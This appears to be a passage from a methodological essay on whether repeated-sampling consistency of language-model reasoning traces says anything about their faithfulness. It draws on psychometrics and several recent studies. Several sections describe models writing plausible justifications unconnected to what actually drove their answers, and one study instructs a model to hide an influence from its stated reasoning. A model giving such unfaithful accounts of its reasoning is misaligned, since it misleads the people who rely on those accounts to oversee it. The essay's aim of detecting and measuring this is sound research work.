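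The samples also have to be newly generated. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, sent the same requests to language-model judges three times and at first found almost no variation. The service relaying the requests had been storing responses, and 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies. Anand noticed the copying only because the records included an identifier for each response.

### Separating the sources of error

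Rerunning a prompt shows how the score varies with the random draws. The score might also change if someone reworded the prompt, set another temperature, used another judge or moved to a newer version of the model. Lee Cronbach, Nageswari Rajaratnam and Goldine Gleser developed generalizability theory in 1963 to handle several such sources of variation at once, and Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is a standard account of it. In this theory, each kind of condition is a facet. A "G study" varies the facets and estimates how much variance each contributes. A "D study" uses these estimates to predict the reliability of other designs.

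Suppose the pharmacist takes 50 cases, four wordings of the prompt and three judges, and draws two fresh traces for every combination, 1,200 in all. She keeps the temperature and model version fixed. The variances below are invented so that they add up to Score A when there is only one wording and one judge:

| Source | Meaning | Variance | Left after averaging 8 samples of one prompt with one judge |
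|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Some cases get better-supported answers than others | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| Question × wording | A new wording raises some cases' ratings and lowers others' | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Question × judge | Judges disagree about which cases are better | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| Samples | Runs of the same prompt differ | 0.040 | 0.005 |

With only one wording and one judge, the variances in the first three rows cannot be separated. The wording and judge have the same effect on a given case in every run, so their effects look like real differences between cases. The three rows add up to the 0.040 that appears as variance between questions for Score A. Resampling one prompt gives a separate estimate of only the last row.

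If she wants a score that would hold for other wordings and judges, the reliability is:

R = σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_qw²/n_w + σ_qj²/n_j + σ_s²/(n_w·n_j·n_s))

Here n_w is the number of wordings, n_j is the number of judges, and n_s is the number of samples for each combination of wording and judge. The variance subscripts match the rows of the table. Eight samples of one wording with one judge now give a reliability of 0.53, not 0.89, and even unlimited samples could not raise it above 0.60. Spreading eight samples over four wordings and two judges gives 0.69.

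All this concerns the ranking of cases. A judge who lowers every rating by the same amount doesn't change the ranking, but puts more cases below a fixed cut-off. If judges' overall strictness had a variance of 0.006 and the overall effect of wording had a variance of 0.002, the two designs would have reliabilities of 0.45 and 0.62 for use with a cut-off.

Evaluators have to decide which conditions are interchangeable. A new wording has to preserve the request, or it creates a different test. Judges likewise have to measure the same thing. Young attributes the gap between the three classifiers of hint mentions to differences in what they measured, and averaging their verdicts would combine different definitions. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, suggests treating temperature like a dose to be chosen and reported,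 rather than as one of many equivalent settings.

### Results from language-model evaluation

Researchers have recently begun to apply the theory to language models, but mostly to judges' ratings and benchmark scores rather than reasoning traces. Their results still give some idea of which sources of error tend to be large.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese-language student essays three times each. Differences between essays on the same topic accounted for 56.7% of the variance, differences in judges' overall strictness for 16.7%, judges' disagreements about particular essays for 14.3%, and variation between repeated gradings by the same judge for only 7.8%.

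These components give real figures to compare with the invented table. Someone who had one judge regrade the essays would estimate the reliability of a single grade at 0.90. If the aim is to rank the essays as any of the judges might, the reliability is 0.72. Averaging three grades from the same judge raises this to 0.77, while averaging one grade from each of three judges raises it to 0.88.

Sunkavalli had set the temperature to 0.7, which produced between 38% and 100% of the variation between repeated grades, depending on the judge. Lowering it would have made each judge look more consistent without making the judges agree with each other. Grades also differed between model versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same essays an average of 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 on a 1,000-point scale.

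Messing's safety example estimates the average rating of a whole benchmark rather than ranking its items. Three judges rated 141 responses from four models. The choice of judge contributed 43.8% of the variance of the average, and disagreements between judges over particular responses contributed another 16.7%. Repeated runs contributed less than 0.5%, because their considerable variation on individual responses mostly cancelled out over the whole set. Rewording alone also contributed less than 0.5%, but differences in how judges reacted to the wordings added 12.4%. In this example and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that included all sources of variance.

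Sampling can account for a larger share of the variation. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that variation within a model makes up 10% to 34% of the total in creative tasks. Reasoning traces leave more room for variation than a single grade does, so the small figures for judges may not apply to traces.

Anand found a ceiling like the one in the invented example when using judges to compare AI systems. With six current models as the possible judges, a single judge's reliability on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, could not exceed 0.80, however many questions it scored. Adding three more judges, one of them deliberately weak, lowered the ceiling to 0.60. Anyone reporting a reliability figure should therefore state which judges it is meant to cover.

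Reliability estimates can be very imprecise. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a reliability of 0.25 for ranking models by safety across four benchmarks and four scaffolds (the software around a model). With only five models, the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to tell whether the rankings are reliable.

A small number of judges or wordings causes the same problem. In a simulated example with three judges, *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) estimates the variance in their strictness at 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. Kishore recommends six to ten wordings, which take little effort to write. Suitable judges are harder to find, so an evaluator with only two or three may have to limit her claims to those judges. Limiting them this way raised the reliability in the simulated example from 0.93 to 0.98, but only because the score no longer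 had to generalize to other judges.

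## Why a reliable score can still miss faithfulness

Suppose the pharmacist has built a trace score with a reliability of 0.95 and wants to know how well it measures faithfulness. She needs a criterion to compare it with, such as how often the answer to each question changes when its traces are edited. Reliability limits how strongly the score and the criterion can correlate. This limit follows from the same model of stable values plus random error that produced the reliability formulas.

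### A ceiling without a floor

Call the score X and the criterion Y:

X = T + E
Y = U + F

T and U are long-run averages, and E and F are random errors. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to T and U, they add nothing to the covariance of X and Y, which equals the covariance of T and U. But they do add to the variances. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations therefore gives:

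corr(X, Y) = corr(T, U) · √(R_X · R_Y)

The observed correlation between a score and a criterion can't exceed √(R_X · R_Y), where R_X and R_Y are their reliabilities, because their true correlation can't exceed 1. Psychometricians call the weakening of correlations by unreliable measurement attenuation. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025), a review of psychological research on language models, gives the example of a personality inventory with a reliability of 0.40. Its correlation with even a perfectly reliable criterion can't exceed √0.40, or about 0.63.

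A very unreliable score is therefore a poor measure of anything, but high reliability only raises the ceiling on the observed correlation. If the score has a reliability of 0.95 and the pharmacist's criterion has a reliability of 0.80, the ceiling is √(0.95 × 0.80) = 0.87. At these same reliabilities, she will observe a correlation of 0.44 if the long-run averages correlate at 0.5, 0.09 if they correlate at 0.1, and 0 if they are unrelated.

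Classical test theory's name for T, the "true score", is misleading because T includes any systematic error, such as a judge model's consistent preference for medical vocabulary. Lin writes that scores can be "reproducible yet invalid".

The formula also assumes that errors in the score are unrelated to errors in the criterion. If the same judge produces both from the same trace, they will share the judge's mistakes, and the observed correlation can exceed the ceiling. The criterion should therefore come from a separate procedure.

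### When more agreement lowers validity

Raising reliability can also make a measure worse. In 1954 the psychologist Jane Loevinger named this the attenuation paradox. *What is The Attenuation Paradox?* (Engelhard, 1993) traces it to earlier work, including Ledyard Tucker's 1946 analysis of tests with equally difficult items. If the items in such a test correlated perfectly, anyone who passed one would pass them all, so the only possible scores would be zero and full marks.

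For example, suppose a test has ten pass-or-fail items of medium difficulty, and the ability it measures is normally distributed. If the items correlate perfectly, the test only splits people into an upper and a lower half, and its score correlates with ability at 0.80. If the items correlate at 1/3, people get a range of scores, and the correlation with ability rises to 0.89. Yet Cronbach's alpha, the usual estimate of reliability from agreement between items, is 1 for the first test and 0.83 for the second.

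Psychometricians disagreed about how much this matters. Lord (1954), in *Some Perspectives on "The Attenuation Paradox in Test Theory"*, argued that an ordinary correlation is the wrong index. With a better index, the paradox remained but over a smaller range, and he thought people greatly exaggerated how often it occurs in real testing. Tucker himself considered it safer for item reliabilities to be too high, according to Engelhard's *Reactions to the Attenuation Paradox*.

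A related problem arises when test developers choose items for how well the items correlate with each other. Smits, van der Ark and Conijn (2017), in *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires*, took ten items from a depression questionnaire that 242 patients had completed. They chose five items to maximize alpha and, separately, five to maximize the correlation with a diagnosis from a clinical interview. Only one item was in both sets. The first set had an alpha of 0.80 and correlated with the diagnosis at 0.33, while the second had an alpha of 0.63 but correlated at 0.40.

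The difference is modest, and some of it could be chance, since the same patients served for choosing and testing the items. But the mathematics behind it is general. If n items have equal variances, each correlates with the criterion at r, and each pair correlates at c, then:

correlation of the total with the criterion = r·√n / √(1 + (n − 1)·c)

Suppose the pharmacist combines five checks on a trace, each of which correlates with her criterion at 0.3. If the checks correlate with each other at 0.2, alpha is 0.56 and their total correlates with the criterion at 0.50. If they correlate with each other at 0.8, alpha rises to 0.95, but the total's correlation with the criterion falls to 0.33, because five checks that nearly duplicate each other provide little more information than one.

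This doesn't contradict the ceiling. Smits and colleagues explain that alpha underestimates reliability when items measure different things, so a test with a low alpha may still be quite reliable. An evaluator who refines a trace score by dropping any check that disagrees with the others could discard the only one that tests whether the answer depended on the trace, and keep five that all test whether the trace reads well. *The Road to Hell Is Paved With Good Intentions* makes a similar criticism of psychological scales, and cites a review in which alpha was often the only psychometric evidence that researchers reported.

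### Two systems with identical samples

In some cases, no formula for agreement can avoid these problems, because a faithful system and an unfaithful one produce exactly the same samples.

Two hypothetical models both answer the pharmacist's original question with B and give the kidney argument in all 20 runs. The first is trace-driven. It writes that the kidney results are poor and computes B from that text, so it would have chosen A if the trace had described the results as normal. The second is prompt-driven. Something in the prompt determines that the answer will be B, and the model writes an argument to support it. It would choose B whatever the trace contained. Both models produce the same wordings of the argument with the same probabilities.

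*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) writes the probability of a trace and an answer as a product:

P(Y, Z | X) = P(Z | X) · P(Y | X, Z)

X is now the prompt, Z the trace and Y the answer. The two models have the same P(Z | X), because they write the same traces with the same frequencies. They also have the same P(Y | X, Z) for every trace they write, because both answer B after each one. They differ only in what they would answer after traces that neither writes, such as one with normal kidney results.

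Any batch of samples is therefore equally likely to come from either model. Majority share, semantic entropy and every other agreement score are calculated from the batch, so they can't distinguish the models, and taking a million samples instead of 20 wouldn't help. In statistical terms, these data do not identify whether the answer depends on the trace.

Editing the trace distinguishes the two models. If the pharmacist changes "poor" to "normal" and lets each model continue from there, the trace-driven model answers A and the prompt-driven model answers B. The edit reveals this difference because it gives the models a trace that sampling never produced.

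*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) draws the same distinction in experiments with synthetic arithmetic, where models go from a starting expression to an intermediate step and then to a solution. A weaker definition of faithfulness requires only that the three be consistent. A stronger one requires that the solution follow the intermediate step even when that step is replaced with a different one. This always happens under perfect stepwise reasoning, but under "skip-step" reasoning the model ignores the intermediate step and works from the starting expression. The stronger definition implies the weaker one, but not vice versa. If each of the three positions had 100 possible expressions, only 100 of the million possible chains would be consistent, and checking those 100 wouldn't show how the model handles the others.

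*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt through the trace to the answer, and unfaithful reasoning as having a shortcut from the prompt to the answer. A model may use both routes, and repeated samples with the same answer cannot measure how much the answer depends on each.

Changing the prompt is another way to get new information. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, suggests altering the factors presented as decisive in a trace and checking whether the model then behaves as the trace implied. This tests a different kind of consistency from agreement between repeated runs. If the pharmacist changes the patient's kidney results in the prompt and the model switches to A, she has evidence that the results mattered. She still doesn't know whether they affected the answer through the trace, because a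 model that answers directly from the prompt could make the same switch.

### What a constant answer hides

The law of total variance shows exactly what sampling can and can't reveal about dependence. Let Y be 1 when the answer is B and 0 when it is A. For a fixed prompt:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | Z)] + Var(E[Y | Z])

The first term is the average variation in the answer once the trace is fixed. The second is the variation in the chance of B across traces. A large second term would be evidence that the answer depends on the trace.

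If all the answers are B, Var(Y) is 0. Neither term can be negative, so both must be 0. This holds both for the prompt-driven model, where no trace could change the answer, and for the trace-driven model, where the traces that would change it were never sampled. So when the answers agree perfectly, which evaluators tend to regard as the best result, sampling gives no information about whether the answer depends on the trace.

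Samples are more useful when answers vary. Suppose a model answers B 80% of the time, so Var(Y) is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. If every kidney argument leads to B and every argument about the severity of the infection leads to A, all of the variance is in the second term. If both arguments lead to B 80% of the time, all of it is in the first term.

A large second term is causal evidence, because random token draws determine which trace the model writes, just as random assignment determines which treatment a patient gets in a trial. But the draws vary the whole trace at once. If the model happens to open with "B looks right" and then sticks to it, the answers will vary with the traces even if the kidney argument that follows has no effect. This inference also requires the evaluator to see everything the model wrote, not just a provider's summary.

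Temperature makes a constant answer even less informative about faithfulness. In the earlier example with scores of 2 for B and 1 for A, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raises the chance that two runs agree from 0.61 to 0.99, although the model's weights stay the same. The pharmacist could use this setting to make almost any model's answers more consistent without making its reasoning more faithful.

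Temperature changes which traces the model tends to write, so it could raise or lower the share of sampled traces that are faithful. Lower temperatures favour the most probable tokens, and if these lead to a stock argument that had no influence on the answer, the model will write that argument more often. Lin adds that the settings with the highest reliability may be the least representative of how people ordinarily use a model.

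### Why unfaithful traces agree

There are ordinary reasons why the prompt-driven model could write the same argument as reliably as a model that uses the argument, so the example is less contrived than it may look.

One reason a reliable score can miss faithfulness is that models learn templates, such as the kidney argument that recommendations of this kind usually contain. Training on many similar worked solutions could make a model's arguments even more alike. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of how reasoning collapses when developers train AI agents by reinforcement learning, separates two quantities that help detect this. H(Z | X) is how much the reasoning Z varies for a given prompt X, and I(X; Z) is how much an observer can learn from the reasoning about which prompt produced it.

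Suppose one model gives every patient the kidney argument, while another uses four different arguments equally often across patients but always the same one for a given patient. Each model repeats its argument whenever it gets the same prompt, so H(Z | X) is 0 for both, but I(X; Z) is 0 bits for the first and 2 bits for the second. The pharmacist can spot the first model by comparing traces across patients, since it will cite poor kidney results even for people with healthy kidneys. The second passes this check, although it may also produce its answer first and then fit an argument to the patient.

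Unfaithful traces can also agree because the same bias affects every run. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which suggesting a wrong answer or reordering multiple-choice options changed models' answers, but the models' stated reasoning did not mention the influence. Such a cue is still present each time the evaluator repeats the prompt. A learned bias, like the one towards B, may persist even if the evaluator rewords the prompt.

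Lin describes a similar effect in personality tests. GPT-3.5's answers to a standard inventory varied less than people's did, across thousands of prompt variations. He suggests that this may reflect familiar wording from the training data rather than a stable trait, because models' answers can lose their apparent coherence when prompts use less familiar phrasing. He also warns that when a question is repeated within one conversation, the model's first reply becomes part of the text it continues from, so later replies may agree with it merely to keep the conversation coherent.

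### People who gave the same wrong reasons

Psychologists have seen this combination of agreement and error in people. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. When asked why, none mentioned its position, and virtually all denied that it could have affected them.

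A second experiment measured the agreement directly. Participants read a long file on a woman applying for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. Participants rated her on four qualities and reported how each detail had affected each rating. Observers who had not read the file, and knew only short descriptions of the details, guessed what the effects would be. The researchers then compared the reports with the guesses and with the actual effects:

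| Rating | Correlation of reports with observers' guesses | Correlation of reports with actual effects |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Agreement between participants and observers was high for all four ratings, but only the reports about intelligence were accurate. Nisbett and Wilson infer that both groups drew on the same cultural theories about what influences such judgements. Their reports would then match whether or not those theories were correct. Language models learn from text full of these theories, so they could produce matching explanations in the same way. Each correlation covers only five details, so the values are imprecise.

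Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge other weaknesses. Some participants may have been right that another factor mattered more than the one under study, and some may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a more basic objection to how people have used the stocking experiment. It argues that the experiment tested whether people knew the psychological causes of their decision, not whether they could observe the decision process itself. In the terms used for traces, the shoppers failed at disclosure, but the experiment doesn't show whether they also failed at correspondence, because they may still have compared the knit of the stockings as they said.

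In the most influential reply, *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argue that people can report what they are currently attending to, and that reports go wrong when researchers ask about something else. Many of the studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed asked for reasons after a delay, or asked how people would have reacted under other conditions. Participants had no memory of the answers and had to infer them. Reports made during a task were much more accurate. In one card-sorting experiment, people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

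A model writes its reasoning trace before its answer, so the trace is more like these concurrent reports than like the shoppers' explanations. It is therefore fair to expect more from traces than from explanations given afterwards. But Ericsson and Simon base their case on a theory of how people put the contents of short-term memory into words, which we cannot assume applies to a language model. The card-sorting result also shows only that people's statements matched their actions. A prompt-driven model would pass that test too, because it always argues for B before answering B.

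More recent evidence is also more favourable to introspection. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between homes or films that differed on nine attributes, then report how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between these reports and the weights estimated from their choices was between 0.57 and 0.86 in three studies. Participants were also more accurate about themselves than observers who had seen all their choices, which suggests that they were not just guessing from their own behaviour.

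Morris and colleagues attribute some of the earlier pessimism to studies that assumed everyone weighs all the attributes, when many people use shortcuts. Whichever side is right about people in general, both tested the reports against evidence of what had affected the choices. Asking people the same question 20 times could not have settled the matter.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Agreement between traces can still be evidence of faithfulness if unfaithful traces tend to vary more than faithful ones. This is plausible in some settings, because a model inventing a justification may have many to choose from, while one that relies on the kidney results is more likely to mention them each time. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) offers some support. It found that one answer-level measure of unfaithfulness rises with uncertainty about the answer, though its measure for whole traces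 shows no clear link.

Bayes' rule shows how much a match is worth. Write F for "the trace is faithful" and M for "a second trace gives the same reasons":

P(F | M) = P(M | F)·P(F) / (P(M | F)·P(F) + P(M | not F)·P(not F))

Suppose that before seeing the second trace, the pharmacist thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the model's trace is faithful, and that faithful traces match 80% of the time. If unfaithful ones match 70% of the time, a match raises the probability slightly:

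(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.63

If the unfaithful ones follow a template and match 90% of the time, the same observation lowers it:

(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.57

So she can't tell whether a match is evidence for or against faithfulness unless she knows how often unfaithful traces match, and she can't learn that by sampling more traces of unknown faithfulness.

*A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probabilistic reasoning in forensics, shows that when witnesses agree, it is reasonable to trust each of them more. This depends on the witnesses having separate chances to be wrong, so a further match counts as another witness only if the same is true of it. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) shows that if there is even a small chance of a failure that affects all the evidence at once, unanimous evidence can reduce confidence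 in a hypothesis.

The first calculation can illustrate this. Suppose the 70% for unfaithful traces is an average of two equally common situations. In one, the model follows a template and every trace matches. In the other, each trace has a 40% chance of matching. Faithful traces still match 80% of the time, independently of each other. The probability of faithfulness then changes as follows:

| Further traces, all matching the first | Probability of faithfulness |
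|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.24 |
| 19 | 0.04 |

A template explains 20 matching traces much better than 19 independent matches, each with an 80% chance of occurring. If the pharmacist had wrongly treated the unfaithful matches as independent too, with a 70% chance each, she would have calculated a 0.95 probability that the traces were faithful.

The steep fall also depends on assuming that faithful traces never match automatically, though they might on an easy question. If half of the faithful cases also match every time, and each trace in the other half has a 60% chance of matching, one match still raises the probability of faithfulness to 0.63, but 19 matches leave it at 0.60, where it started. The same 20 traces can therefore support a probability of 0.95, 0.60 or 0.04, depending on the assumptions. To choose between these figures, an evaluator needs match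 rates from traces already known to be faithful or unfaithful.

### Faithful traces that disagree

Low agreement is just as ambiguous. A model might calculate 25 × 12 by adding 250 and 50 in one run and by multiplying 100 by 3 in another. Each trace can be faithful to its own run, although the two share only the answer. Similarly, a model might choose B because of the kidney results in one run and because of a drug interaction in the next. It would get a lower trace agreement score for reporting this accurately than for always writing the kidney argument.

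This variation also complicates definitions of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers often assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) points out that this assumption is hard to apply to language models, because the same model can give different answers and explanations for an identical input. The assumption can also fail in the other direction, since the trace-driven and prompt-driven models make identical predictions by different processes.

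Random sampling also limits what a trace can explain. If B has a 73% chance at the decisive token and A has 27%, the reasons in the trace may explain why B was more likely, but they can't fully explain why one run produced B and the next produced A, because that depends partly on a random draw the trace doesn't mention. A definition of faithfulness therefore has to specify whether the trace should explain the answer in one particular run or the model's tendency to give that answer.

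Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that evaluators should not treat a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness. Repeated sampling helps if the evaluator tests each sample instead of just comparing them. If the pharmacist edits the kidney results in all 20 traces and the answer changes in 14, she can estimate that the answer depends on that step in about 70% of runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 85%.

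## Studies that measure consistency and faithfulness together

To test whether consistency predicts faithfulness, an evaluator can score both on the same questions and check whether the scores rise together. Few researchers have done this, and their results conflict. Much of the conflict comes from how they measured faithfulness. Some criteria count a changed answer as a sign of faithfulness, which lowers the scores of stable answers, while others score stable answers higher.

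### Deleting the facts that a model cites

Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) made the most direct comparison in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*. They drew 150 questions at random from MedQA-USMLE, a set of medical exam questions that each describe a patient and offer five answers. Six models wrote step-by-step reasoning, listed the key clinical concepts behind their choice and picked an answer.

To measure consistency, Bolla and colleagues put every question to every model ten times at temperature 0.7. They recorded the share of runs with the same answer, the average cosine similarity of the reasoning texts and the overlap between the lists of concepts. To measure faithfulness, they had the model answer once and cite five concepts. They then deleted one concept at a time from the question and asked again:

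causal faithfulness score = cited concepts whose deletion changes the answer / all cited concepts

If a model cites poor kidney results as its reason for choosing antibiotic B, for example, deleting them from the question should change its answer. This tests whether the factors the model names affected the answer, which is one half of disclosure. It can't reveal a factor the model left out, such as the senior doctor's preference. It also doesn't show whether the answer depends on the trace, because only the question is edited.

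Only about a quarter of the cited concepts passed. The paper's headline figure is 23.3%, but its separate results for correct and incorrect answers imply 25%. Across the 900 combinations of model and question, the correlation between answer agreement and the faithfulness score was −0.466. It was negative for all six models, ranging from −0.32 to −0.65. Correct answers scored 0.212 on average and incorrect ones 0.398. Bolla and colleagues suggest that a model that always gives the same answer may have a stable shortcut, and may justify the answer afterwards with plausible clinical language.

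Random variation could also produce this pattern. Bolla and colleagues report no control in which the model answers the unedited question again. Suppose a model ignores every deletion. It gives its usual answer 95% of the time on one question and 70% on another, with a single alternative answer in each case. Its second answer will differ from its first 9.5% of the time on the stable question and 42% on the unstable one. The unstable question therefore gets a much higher faithfulness score, although the deletions had no effect on either.

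Their worked example, a newborn with a heart defect, has this problem. They count "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism" as causal because the model's answer changed after they deleted these terms. But the case as they summarize it mentions neither, except that one answer option is low parathyroid hormone. If there was nothing to delete, they gave the model the same question twice and got two different answers.

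Another of their tests provides a rough baseline. They had GPT-4o-mini reword each question three times while keeping all the clinical details, and recorded how often the answer changed:

| Model | Answer agreement | Similarity of reasoning | Answer changed after deletion | Answer changed after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.92 | 0.89 | 25% | 16% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.83 | 0.83 | 28% | 30% |
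| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 0.92 | 0.66 | 33% | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 13% | 14% |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.96 | 0.84 | 23% | 10% |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.73 | 0.79 | 28% | 51% |

For GLM, MiniMax and OpenBioLLM, harmless rewording changed the answer at least as often as deleting a supposedly important fact. Rewording is probably too strict a baseline, since rewriting a whole question changes it more than removing a phrase does. DeepSeek and MedGemma changed their answers more than twice as often after deletions as after rewording, which suggests that they use some of the facts they cite.

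The most extreme result is also hard to explain by noise. On the questions where MedGemma's answers agreed least, deletions changed its answer 90% of the time, but redrawing the answer at random from five options would change it at most 80% of the time on average. However, this group can contain at most about 16 questions, because MedGemma was so consistent overall.

Easy questions may also explain the negative correlation. If a patient has both poor kidney results and a drug interaction, either may be enough to rule out antibiotic A. Deleting one leaves the other, so the model still picks B. Both facts then count as unused, even if the model relied on both. Questions with this much evidence also tend to get consistent answers. MiniMax scored 0.035 on the questions that the models found easiest and 0.382 on the hardest. Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that redundant clues can remain after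 a deletion, and they propose deleting several concepts at once in future work.

They offer weaker evidence on trace agreement, which they do not correlate with faithfulness question by question. The table's averages for the two measures have a rank correlation of −0.81 across the six models, mainly because DeepSeek had the most varied reasoning and the highest faithfulness score. Six models are too few to establish a general pattern.

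Bolla and colleagues also warn against relying on agreement between different models. Pairs of models chose the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8%. The low overlap is not very striking, because two lists of five that share one concept overlap by only 11%, and lists from repeated runs of a single model overlapped by 3% to 14%. The paper describes no step for merging synonyms, so "renal impairment" and "poor kidney function" may have counted as different concepts.

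### Uncertainty after a single trace

Liu, Zhang and Lei report a result more favourable to consistency in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*. By their measure, the more certain a model is of its answer, the more faithful the answer tends to be.

They first have another language model read the trace and identify which earlier steps are enough to derive the answer. These are the answer's support. They then compare the original model's probabilities for the answer in three contexts: the question with the whole trace, the question with only the support, and the question alone. Writing these as p_all, p_support and p_none:

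D1 = Σ KL(p_all ‖ p_support)
D2 = Σ KL(p_support ‖ p_none)
answer-level unfaithfulness = D1 / (D1 + D2)

The sums run over the tokens of the answer. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

KL(p ‖ r) = Σ_i p(i) log(p(i) / r(i))

D1 therefore measures the influence of steps outside the stated argument, and D2 measures the influence of the argument itself. Suppose a trace includes three statements: the kidney results are poor, A is hard on the kidneys, and doctors often prescribe B. The first two are the support. If B has a probability of 95% after the whole trace, 90% after the support and 60% after the question alone, D1 is 0.017, D2 is 0.226 and the unfaithfulness is 0.07. A score for the whole trace adds up the same quantities for every step and the answer.

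Liu, Zhang and Lei tested five open models on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of questions that require combining several facts. They measured uncertainty as the average entropy of the model's predictions for the answer tokens. Uncertainty correlated positively with answer-level unfaithfulness for every model and dataset, with rank correlations from 0.33 to 0.80. It had no clear association with whole-trace unfaithfulness, and for the largest model, Qwen3-30B, those correlations were 0.04 to 0.15.

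They took one response per question at temperature 0, so they did not measure sampling consistency. The entropy of the answer after a given trace is a proxy for the variation left once the trace is fixed, but answers also vary across repeated samples because the traces differ. The proxy could therefore miss most of the disagreement between samples in models that settle on an answer while writing the trace.

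Part of the correlation may also come from the formula, because both the entropy and D1 depend on p_all. Suppose the steps outside the support raise B's score by 0.5 relative to A's. If this takes B's probability from 38% to 50%, D1 is 0.031. If it takes it from 98.9% to 99.3%, D1 is 0.001. The same change in score produces a D1 about 30 times smaller when the model is nearly certain, so confident answers will tend to look faithful. In line with this, D1 alone correlated with entropy more strongly than the unfaithfulness ratio did, at 0.48 to 0.88.

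Some evidence counts against this explanation. Liu, Zhang and Lei applied the same formula to the intermediate steps, comparing each step's unfaithfulness with its own entropy. The association weakened with distance from the answer and sometimes became slightly negative, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee a positive correlation. But a reasoning step's entropy may mostly reflect the many ways of wording it, so it is hard to compare with the entropy of a short answer. A cleaner test would estimate uncertainty from a separate batch of samples.

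The measure responded to a hidden influence. When Liu, Zhang and Lei told Qwen3-30B that an expert agreed with its original answer and instructed it not to mention this, its answer-level unfaithfulness on one mathematics set rose from 0.031 to 0.050, but the whole-trace score did not rise. Replacing the model that identified the support had little effect on the main correlation on that set.

Still, the measure works poorly for the hypothetical prompt-driven model, which consistently answers B whatever its trace contains. Removing steps would barely change that model's probabilities, so D1 and D2 would both be close to zero, and their ratio would be almost arbitrary.

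### Scores for 1, 5 and 20 samples

In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta asked whether sampling more reasoning paths makes the reasoning more faithful. Four models solved 100 GSM8K problems at temperature 0.7, with 1, 5 or 20 paths per problem. Mehta compared each path's answer with the one that the model gave at temperature 0 when told not to explain. A path scored 1 for faithfulness if the two answers differed, on the grounds that the reasoning must have mattered, and 0 if they matched. The average scores were:

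| Model | 1 path | 5 paths | 20 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.540 | 0.510 | 0.499 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.270 | 0.891 | 0.661 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.440 | 0.476 | 0.541 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.260 | 0.212 | 0.217 |

Mehta attributes Claude's jump to "overthinking", suggesting that the model doubts its correct first answers when it has to generate several paths. This can't be right if the paths are independent samples, as the method requires. Every path then starts from the same prompt, and the model has no information about how many others there will be. If F_i is the score of path i, then:

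E[(F_1 + ... + F_N) / N] = E[F_1]

The expected score is the same for 1, 5 and 20 paths, and taking more paths only makes the average more precise. Chance can't explain the jump either, because the standard error of 100 yes-or-no scores averaging 0.27 is only 0.044. Something else must have differed between the conditions.

Missing data is one possibility. Mehta reports that Claude's accuracy was 74.3% with both 5 and 20 paths, but accuracy on 100 problems has to be a whole percentage. A score of 26 out of 35 or 52 out of 70 would produce 74.3%. However, Mehta's breakdown by difficulty implies 74% with 20 paths, since Claude got 78 problems right with one path, then got 18 of these wrong and 14 others right with 20 paths.

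Other figures are hard to reconcile. Mehta reports about 10,400 requests, or 26 per problem for each model. The 1, 5 and 20 paths would use all 26, leaving none for the answers without explanation. The 95% interval around Claude's first score runs from 0.23 to 0.31, but 100 yes-or-no scores would give roughly 0.18 to 0.36.

Failed requests could have caused the jump if the software treated a missing answer as different from the path's answer and scored it as faithful. This is speculation, but until someone explains the discrepancies, Claude's results are not evidence for or against faithfulness.

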